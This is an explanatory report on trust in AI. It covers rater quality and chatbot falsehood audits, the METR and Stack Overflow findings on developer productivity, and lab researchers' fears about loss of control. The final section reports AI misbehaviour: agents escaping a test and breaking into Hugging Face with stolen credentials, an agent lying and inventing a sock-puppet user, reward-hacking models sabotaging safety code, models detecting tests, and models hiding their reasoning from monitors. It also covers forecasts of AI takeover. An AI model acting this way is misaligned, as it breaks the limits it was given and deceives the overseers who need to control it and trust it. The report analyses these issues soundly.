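If raters choose the better answer 80% of the time, the formula fits best when that answer scores about 1.4 points higher. If they choose it only 40% of the time, the formula fits best when the better answer scores about 0.4 points lower, and training then pushes the language model towards the worse answer.

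The assumption that raters err independently is also doubtful. When GlobalLogic's raters disagreed, they held meetings to settle it, and one told Bansal that in practice the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answer. Andrew Lauzon, another GlobalLogic rater, described instructions to ask Gemini instead of doing independent research. If all five raters copy one source that is right 80% of the time, their majority answer is also right only 80% of the time. So the raters' complaints about expertise and pressure to agree are more worrying than their complaints about ordinary mistakes.

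### How often chatbots repeat falsehoods

Poor working conditions are at best indirect evidence that a chatbot is unreliable, and anyone can test the finished product. Bansal's November article cites an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports how ten leading chatbots responded to false claims in the news. The share of answers that refuted the claim can be calculated from the other two figures.

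| Response to a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer or did not refute it | 31% | 0% |
| Refuted it | 51% | 65% |

Chatbots repeated almost twice as many falsehoods as a year earlier, but they also refuted more. Most of the change came from chatbots answering questions they would previously have declined, partly because they could now search the web. But even among the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose from about 26% to 35%. Results varied a lot between companies. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17%, while a chatbot from Inflection reached 57%.

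The comparison depends heavily on which months NewsGuard chose. Its first audit in 2024 found 90 false answers out of 300, or 30%, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported a rate of 20%, and a month later the rate was 35%. Each round uses only ten false claims, so one or two difficult ones can move the result. The latest public overall figure, from January 2026, is a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard ran the audit again in May but gives those results only to people who request the report.

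These figures don't measure the error rate in ordinary use. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, a third of the prompts are neutral questions about the claim, a third assume it is true, and a third are deliberate attempts to produce misinformation. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends this mixture by arguing that real users include people with agendas. That is fair, but most people asking a chatbot about a recipe or a tax form have no such agenda. NewsGuard also sells its own news chatbot, so it benefits when other chatbots look bad.

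The wording of a question greatly affects how accurately chatbots answer it. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), the strongest chatbots correctly answered 88% to 96% of multiple-choice questions about the day's news. When the researchers added a false detail to the question, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%.

A family that swaps its chatbot for a search engine will not necessarily see fewer falsehoods. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that the chatbots refuted the false claims about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary results, though Google's summaries did better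 than Microsoft's. Blocking AI summaries, as some of GlobalLogic's raters do, looks like a better idea than giving up chatbots.

### Are these raters typical, and are the answers they see?

A dozen interviews can show that some raters hold a view, but not how many do. The union's study estimates that AI companies probably rely on tens of thousands of data workers. Even if only 1% of 20,000 workers warned their families off AI, a journalist would have 200 people to choose from. People with a grievance are also more likely to talk to a reporter, although confidentiality agreements and fear of dismissal keep some of them quiet.

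The survey of 160 workers is bigger but has a similar problem, because the organisers recruited through worker networks and social media after testing the questions on union members. Of the workers surveyed, 74% were concerned about AI's contribution to disinformation. Pew found nearly as much concern about inaccurate information among both the public and AI experts, though the questions differed.

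Another group of data workers was much more positive. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) had about 230 people label Reddit posts, and 70% of them fully or somewhat trusted large language models, while 15% distrusted them. These people were labelling human writing and had not necessarily seen a chatbot's failures up close, so their answers don't refute what Bansal's raters said, but they make it risky to assume that data workers in general distrust AI.

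Raters also see an unusual selection of answers. Developers sometimes ask them to "stump" a model, and a former worker for the contractor Outlier said workers had two hours to make one fail and weren't paid if they couldn't. A rater who had been at GlobalLogic for almost two years had seen "a lot of crazy stuff that probably doesn't go out to the public". Someone who spends all day looking for failures will probably overestimate how often ordinary users meet them. But some of what raters see evidently does reach the public. The GlobalLogic rater wasn't surprised when AI Overviews told a user in 2024 to put glue on pizza.

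Their scepticism may make them better at the job. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of how people check AI's suggestions, warns that people with favourable attitudes to AI may correct too few of its errors. Raters can know that they had 15 minutes for a task or no training in medicine without seeing a representative sample of answers. Their accounts are much better evidence about how companies check answers than about how often the released chatbots are wrong.

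Some workers were more concerned about the companies behind AI than about the chatbot's mistakes. A former AI trainer, writing in The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, after 18 months in the job, concluded that people should fear the few billionaires who control AI rather than the technology itself. The writer based this conclusion on how the companies treated their workers, which a more accurate chatbot would not change.

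## Why do software engineers use AI tools they do not fully trust?

Software engineers can run the code an AI tool writes and see whether it works, whereas contract raters often have to judge answers they cannot check. Most engineers now use such tools, many for hours a day, yet few would rely on the output for important decisions. This is a sensible way to use a tool that saves time, as long as its mistakes are easy to find. But engineers may misjudge how much time they are saving. In a 2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

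### Use has risen, but trust is harder to track

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them every year. Up to 2025, the surveys showed rising use of AI tools and falling trust in them. The share of respondents using the tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *A look back before we look forward*, 2026). Between 2024 and 2025, the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33% (The Decoder, *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, 2025), and the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46% (Stack Overflow press release, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low*, 2025).

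Stack Overflow (2025) asked respondents how much they trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their work, with answers from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". Only 3% chose "highly trust". The results varied a little with experience:

| Group in 2025 | Use AI daily | Trust its accuracy | Distrust its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to code | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| 1–5 years' work experience | 56% | 34% | 43% |
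| 5–10 years | 53% | 33% | 46% |
| More than 10 years | 47% | 31% | 47% |

The most experienced programmers were the most distrustful, though only by a few points, and nearly half of them used AI every day anyway. The most common complaint, from 66% of respondents, was about solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time.

In 2026 the survey drew 30,903 responses, and Stack Overflow (2026) changed the question. It now asked about the output of AI tools or agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own) and offered answers with conditions attached:

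| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow added up the first four answers and announced that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The two figures are not comparable, because someone who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. The 31% also looks like a mistake, since trust was 33% in the 2025 results.

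The most popular answer in 2026 was to rely on AI only when its output is easy to verify. This barely counts as trust under Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition, because an engineer who does this accepts very little vulnerability.

Stack Overflow's question about attitudes changed less between 2025 and 2026. The share of respondents who were favourable towards using AI tools at work went from 60% to 62%. The "very favorable" share rose from 23% to 32%, but Stack Overflow had also changed the next option down from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable", which may have led some people to choose "very favorable" instead.

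The share using AI reached 83% in 2026, according to Antipov's Russian news report on the survey, *Программисты подсели на ИИ, но верить ему по-прежнему боятся* (2026). The comparison with earlier years is also rough. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that the 2026 survey asked people to tick the kinds of AI tool they used, while earlier surveys asked whether they used any. It also warns that respondents are volunteers, whom Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% reported visiting the site less for simple questions now that AI can answer them. Programmers who have stopped visiting altogether are presumably less likely to see the survey, so it may miss some of the keenest AI users. Stack Overflow also has a commercial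 interest in programmers saying they don't trust AI on its own, because it sells its archive of human answers to companies as a way to make AI more trustworthy.

Surveys of attitudes also don't show whether teams produce better software. Writing code takes up only 25% to 35% of the work, according to the blogger Dubach (2026), so a tool that doubled coding speed would speed up the whole process by about a fifth at most. Google's DORA research programme studies how well teams deliver software, and its *Survey Questions* asks respondents how they use AI on the main application they work on. Dubach reports that DORA linked AI adoption to higher throughput (teams deliver more changes) and to greater instability (more of those changes cause problems). Google sells AI coding tools and so has an interest in the first result, which makes the second more believable. Neither result shows that AI was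 the cause, since teams in a hurry may both adopt AI sooner and break more things.

### When an unreliable tool is worth using

A tool that gets most steps right can still fail at most long jobs. Suppose it gets each step right 90% of the time, and a job has ten steps, each depending on the one before. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An engineer who checks only at the end will find something wrong about two times in three, while one who checks every step before the next begins will correct one step on average. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless run would be about 90%, so small improvements in reliability make a large difference to how much work people can hand over.

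Even a tool that fails often may be worth trying. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Getting an AI draft and reviewing it takes 15 minutes, and one draft in five is so bad that the engineer throws it away and does the task by hand. The average time is:

15 + (0.2 × 60) = 27 minutes

That is less than half the time it takes to do everything by hand. The tool would save time on average as long as fewer than three drafts in four failed, so an engineer who expected most drafts to be useless could still be right to ask for one.

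The result depends on spotting every bad draft. Suppose the reviewer misses half of them, and each missed error later takes five hours to trace and repair. One task in ten then needs redoing by hand, and another one in ten leads to a repair:

15 + (0.1 × 60) + (0.1 × 300) = 51 minutes

Most of the saving is gone. If the repair took eight hours, the average would be 69 minutes, and the engineer would be better off without AI. More careful review may not help much either. If drafting and reviewing well enough to catch every failure took 45 minutes, the average would be 57 minutes. These calculations somewhat overstate the case against AI, because code written by hand also has hidden errors and only the extra ones should count against the tool. But they show why the time spent checking can matter more than the error rate.

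Programmers seem to use AI more where they can check its work. Stack Overflow found that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they already know, and 61% use it for debugging, where they can rerun the program to see if the fault is gone. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, where customers may encounter an error before an engineer does. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that about 75% rated AI useful for implementation, but only 35% rated it useful for communication. It suggests this is partly because code can be run and tested, while the quality of an email is a matter of judgement.

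### METR's 2025 trial: slower, but feeling faster

Engineers can only make this sort of calculation if they know roughly how much time the tool saves. A randomised trial run in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, suggests that many don't. METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. They picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting up big ones so that each would take an hour or two. METR then chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. Otherwise, the developers could have used AI only for the tasks that suited it, which would have made the tools look more useful than they are.

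When METR allowed developers to use AI, their tasks took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but they believed AI had made them 20% faster. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, and the developer thought it had taken about 48.

Anthropic (2025) gives good reason to doubt that the slowdown METR found applied to programming in general, even at the time. METR's developers were working on large, complicated projects that they knew extremely well, and Anthropic's own engineers say they tend not to use AI under those conditions. The slowdown is also weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, which are far more capable.

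The error in the developers' estimates is harder to dismiss. They were experts on the code and had done the work themselves, yet they were wrong about whether AI had helped or hurt. Watching a tool write code may feel quicker than writing it because it takes less effort. Better models won't necessarily fix that, so engineers today may be right that AI speeds them up but wrong about how much.

### Later studies found a speed-up, but not its size

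METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The design was similar, but it paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

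Becker and colleagues think these figures are probably too low. By then, many developers did not want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One participant admitted to avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Timing had also become unreliable because people worked on something else while an agent was running. Becker and colleagues conclude that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but that their data are only very weak evidence of how much.

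*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, suggests that developers were partly right about where AI helps. It found a speed-up of 12% on tasks where they expected large savings and 5% on the rest, though they greatly overestimated the savings on the first group. The reanalysis uses the original data, so it is missing the same tasks.

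METR has since tried several methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. The results vary widely:

- One METR researcher collected 5,305 records of seven colleagues' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. In METR (2026), the time saved on these tasks ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13. Tasks that people did without Claude Code were left out, and the model's estimates could be wrong.
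- METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. People may use the time they save on things that weren't worth doing before.
- In a November 2026 pilot, participants spent eight hours making a piece of AI training software run faster, and METR randomly gave them either a newer or an older Claude model. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is a speed-up of 1.8 times over an older AI, so it does not tell us how either group would have done without any.

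METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey of 349 workers. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected for it. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. It also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It found published work for two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

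These errors matter for AI companies' assessments of their own systems because the companies use their employees' impressions as evidence. METR points out that the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 drew on surveys of fewer than 20 people, and a later card on a 130-person poll in the company's chat system. If those employees overestimate AI's help as the developers in METR's study did, the company will think its models are closer to automating research than they are. In a safety assessment, that mistake would at least err on the side of caution.

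Code output is easier to measure than time saved, but it is at least as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a big assumption, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

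METR also examined how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found roughly twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't easily judge between these estimates.

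### How Anthropic's engineers decide what to check

Even engineers at an AI company may use its model often without fully trusting it. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of Claude Code sessions. Respondents used Claude in 59% of their work and thought it made them 50% more productive, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to it.

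Some people may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking, and others only light checking. In the interviews, engineers said they handed over tasks that were boring, self-contained or easy to verify, and code that they would soon throw away. They mostly kept design decisions and anything that depended on knowing how the organisation worked. Some used Claude mainly on unfamiliar subjects, where it saved the most effort. Others used it mainly on subjects they knew, because they could spot its mistakes only there. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that it took experience to see what was wrong with it. Errors of this kind make the result of the calculation above less favourable.

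Many engineers started with small requests and gradually moved on to harder ones. One compared this to using Google Maps at first only for unknown routes and eventually for the daily commute. The session records fit that account. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in an average session rose from about 10 to 21, and the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Engineers may have had good reason to intervene less as the models improved, but the records don't show whether the unchecked work was correct.

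Anthropic's figures are probably biased in Claude's favour. The survey was not anonymous, keen users may have been more likely to answer, and employees may have been reluctant to criticise the company's product. The 50% figure is also the kind of self-estimate that METR's trial had called into question. Anthropic acknowledges all of this. It also found that some employees spent considerably more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did.

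Several of those interviewed worried about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Engineers need programming skill to check Claude's work, but they may lose that skill if Claude does most of the programming. One was less concerned about being able to code unaided than about being able to use AI safely. Some occasionally worked without Claude to stay in practice, while others thought they would never need the lost skills again. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, according to Antipov, almost 59% of respondents gave a reason for deliberately avoiding AI at work or in their studies. The most common reason, at 17%, was fear of losing their skills or training their own replacement.

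By 2026, time as well as skill limited how much AI work engineers could check. Anthropic's October 2026 study of employment at the company found that human attention limits how much of the agents' output people can read. Agents logged six times as many hours as the staff, so an employee who did nothing but review would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. Much of that work, such as running tests, doesn't need a reader, but employees also have other things to do. They can leave some of the rest unread or ask another AI to check it, in which case they have to decide how much to trust the second AI.

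## Why do some researchers at AI companies fear the systems they develop?

Some researchers at the companies that train frontier models worry more about losing control of systems that work extremely well than about missing a system's mistakes, which is the main worry of software engineers who distrust AI tools. These researchers know that training can reward cheating, and that a model may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Many also doubt that companies in such intense competition would slow down if they had to. Some of their colleagues think the problems are solvable, and there seems to be no published survey of how many people hold each view.

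### What employees told Axios

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published on the news site Axios on 24 November, gives the broadest account of these fears. It draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to them, many employees no longer believe that the companies' strongest internal models, which have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests, can be released safely. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

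Mills does not name the sources for any of this. "Many" could also mean almost any number, since Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

Some people at AI companies have voiced this worry publicly. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models act as people intend), wrote that AI development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised a proposal from the company's chief scientist to limit development across the industry.

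In its reply to Axios, neither company disputed that employees were worried. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and pointed to a recent training delay. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which matters because employees are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

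Keeping a model internal would stop the public from misusing it, but would offer less protection against a model that nobody can control. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents were looking for information for a task. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible.

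### Why good test results may not reassure researchers

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning, in which an automatic check scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. But the score only approximates what the developer wants. If a model gets the top score whenever a program passes its tests, it may learn to make the tests pass without fixing the program. More capable models tend to be better at gaming rewards in this way.

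Researchers at Anthropic found that training in which a model learns to cheat on programming tasks can also make it behave badly in other settings. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected. When asked to work on code for safety research, it also tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

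The researchers had set the model up to cheat, so the 12% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary models would do this. They also found a simple remedy. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable on those tasks, the model still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. These results could reasonably support pessimism, because training has side effects nobody intended, or optimism, because researchers can find and fix them.

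In a less artificial case, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave a Claude agent a challenge earlier in 2026. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the agent posted malicious code on a public site, then lied to the person responsible for the project and invented a user to support its request. The case shows an agent using unacceptable means to finish a task, but it doesn't show that reward gaming during training was the cause.

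Testing is meant to catch such behaviour before release, but models can sometimes recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, trained models not to break rules covertly. In one model, covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs. But models also broke the rules less when they were aware of being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at spotting tests, and the researchers could not say how much.

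Researchers also read the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer, because a plan to break a rule might appear there. But the written reasoning may leave out what actually determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

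An omission is not necessarily a deception, and people also leave things out when they explain their decisions. Mills' sources make a stronger claim, that the newest internal models have hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them. The companies have not published enough about those models for outsiders to check this.

These problems are worse in combination. A researcher who suspects that training has taught a model to cheat would normally test it and read its reasoning. If the model can recognise the test and its reasoning is incomplete, neither check is very informative. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many current safety methods would then stop working.

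### Why people who are afraid keep building

It may seem strange to fear a technology and keep developing it. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* explains how competition can make this feel like the responsible thing to do. Its author, Shaya Zarkesh (2026), joined Anthropic in October 2024, led an internal research infrastructure team, and left in about August 2026. The argument goes roughly as follows:

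1. Someone will build extremely powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. Anthropic is more careful than its competitors.
3. It is therefore better for the world if Anthropic stays ahead.
4. A safety measure that would make Anthropic fall behind could then do more harm than good.

Each step is plausible if you accept the one before. But a company that reasons this way can justify almost any compromise, as long as it thinks badly enough of its rivals. Zarkesh worries that this gives Anthropic a reason to keep thinking badly of them. If OpenAI turned out to be trustworthy, Anthropic's employees would find it harder to justify their own work. Zarkesh found that possibility deeply unsettling. Zarkesh did not recognise the full extent of this motivated reasoning until after leaving.

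According to the letter, Anthropic was originally unsure whether to do capabilities research, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see faster progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Competition may not be the only reason for these changes, since a company can also learn that a rule was badly designed. The criticism is more convincing because Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its safety research and for recent sacrifices, including bringing in outside evaluators.

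The plan to stay ahead also depends on having a large enough lead. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique by CA23 (2026), describes the plan as racing to the most capable AI that Anthropic thinks it can control, then pausing to use the lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If that is right, the race would leave very little time for safety research. However, CA23 accepts that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy and has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

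Money adds to the pressure. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and its market value reached about $1.76 trillion on the first day of trading before falling back towards $1 trillion. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Anthropic replied that it wants to show a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that companies compete on safety too.

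Employees at more than one frontier company told Axios that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. These employees distrust their companies and also doubt that the systems are safe. The claim that executives are out of touch is hard to reconcile with their public statements, since Altman has endorsed limits on development and Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The employees may instead think that executives understand the risks but will not act on them.

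### What researchers said when they left

The best-known departures in 2024 were from OpenAI. Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling AI smarter than people, resigned in May and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had also struggled to get enough computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left a month earlier, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as AI approached human-level ability. Both complaints were mainly about the company, and Leike soon joined Anthropic, another AI developer.

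Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more powerful AI, was less accusatory. He left in October 2024, partly to be able to publish more freely, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left the following month, later said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development. Adler now also criticizes Anthropic, and told Nolan that many fellow researchers consider it the company most likely to get everyone killed. The claim is striking, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they thought it was not taking safety seriously enough, but it is hearsay about an unknown number of people.

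The departures that drew most attention in 2026 were from Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards, resigned in February with a letter warning that the world was "in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry. Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

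Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he didn't claim it was fake. He thought researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone. Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon.

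Hubinger and Coxon appear to agree about much of the danger, yet one stayed and the other left. People who resign may have lost faith in the company, or may no longer think they can make it safer from the inside, without being more frightened than those who stay.

Leaving can also be expensive, which probably discourages some people. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon resigned two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said it would not enforce such terms. Kokotajlo also joined other current and former employees in an open letter calling for a "right to warn". Coxon's and Kokotajlo's willingness to give up shares is good evidence that they are sincere,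 but they could still be mistaken about the risk.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Researchers who stay may also worry about losing their jobs if they speak too freely. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. It later named them: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays the company's first explanation, that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

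The researchers gave their account of the firings in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak said the company attributed his firing to the way he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

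OpenAI disputed this. It said that its investigation had found violations of clear policies, that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work required a high degree of trust.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company may have good reasons to protect information about its models, and a researcher may break a rule because they think an evaluator needs to know something. OpenAI has not said what the three shared. To judge whether their dismissal was fair, we would need to know that, which rules applied, and whether the company had punished similar breaches before.

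The researchers also feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. That could happen even if the dismissals were justified. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are risky, so they may find it easiest to say less.

### Paul Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human ratings, made one of the most alarming recent forecasts. He led alignment research at OpenAI, later headed safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026, he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

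Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the important decisions on Earth, and people couldn't stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover would not have to kill everyone. His estimates therefore can't be compared directly with Hubinger's estimate, which was about human extinction.

On a podcast a week later, Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies took no precautions that slowed them down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development continued at its current pace. If only a superintelligence could take over, the last two figures would imply that one built at full speed would do so more than 30% of the time (0.10 ÷ 0.33). Both figures are judgements,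 and small changes in either would make a large difference to the result.

Christiano's evidence includes hundreds of recent mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. His main practical concern is security. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both companies' systems, with enough access to take most of their research on algorithms. If the companies later had to slow down for safety, a thief could carry on without them. He therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he expects to take at least months and possibly a year.

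This part of the argument should appeal even to people who think Christiano's takeover estimate is far too high, because theft would also be a problem for a company with perfectly obedient models. But he acknowledges that few people share his view on pausing. He was speaking as a private citizen, so his estimates do not represent the views of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### Insiders who are less worried

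Some insiders reject the fears almost entirely. In October 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He has argued that language models lack the understanding and planning ability a dangerous system would need, and that a system can be highly intelligent without wanting to dominate. The claim about ability looks weaker after a year in which an unreleased version of Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

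LeCun's point about motives has held up better. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who shares Christiano's fears, accepts much the same premise. According to Field, he said in Toronto that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. If so, intelligence alone makes a system neither hostile nor friendly, and the disagreement is about how well developers can choose its goals. The reward-gaming experiments suggest that they can't yet do so reliably.

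Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned about catastrophic risks but seems less frightened by the odds than Hubinger. Asked in a September interview whether AI could kill all humans, he said that the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high". *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) quotes this as an example of evasion. It is hard to know what number Amodei had in mind, since people may disagree about whether a 5% chance, for example, is low or intolerable.

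A larger group probably thinks the dangers are real but manageable. Joe Carlsmith worked for years at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy on whether powerful AI would arrive soon and turn out badly. In September 2025, he gave a talk on giving AIs safe motivations, which set out how researchers might solve the technical part of the alignment problem (Carlsmith, 2025). Two months later he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character, a move he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). People who want to make AI safe have a reason to work at the companies that train the models, so even if a company is full of people worried about AI, they may not want to stop developing it.

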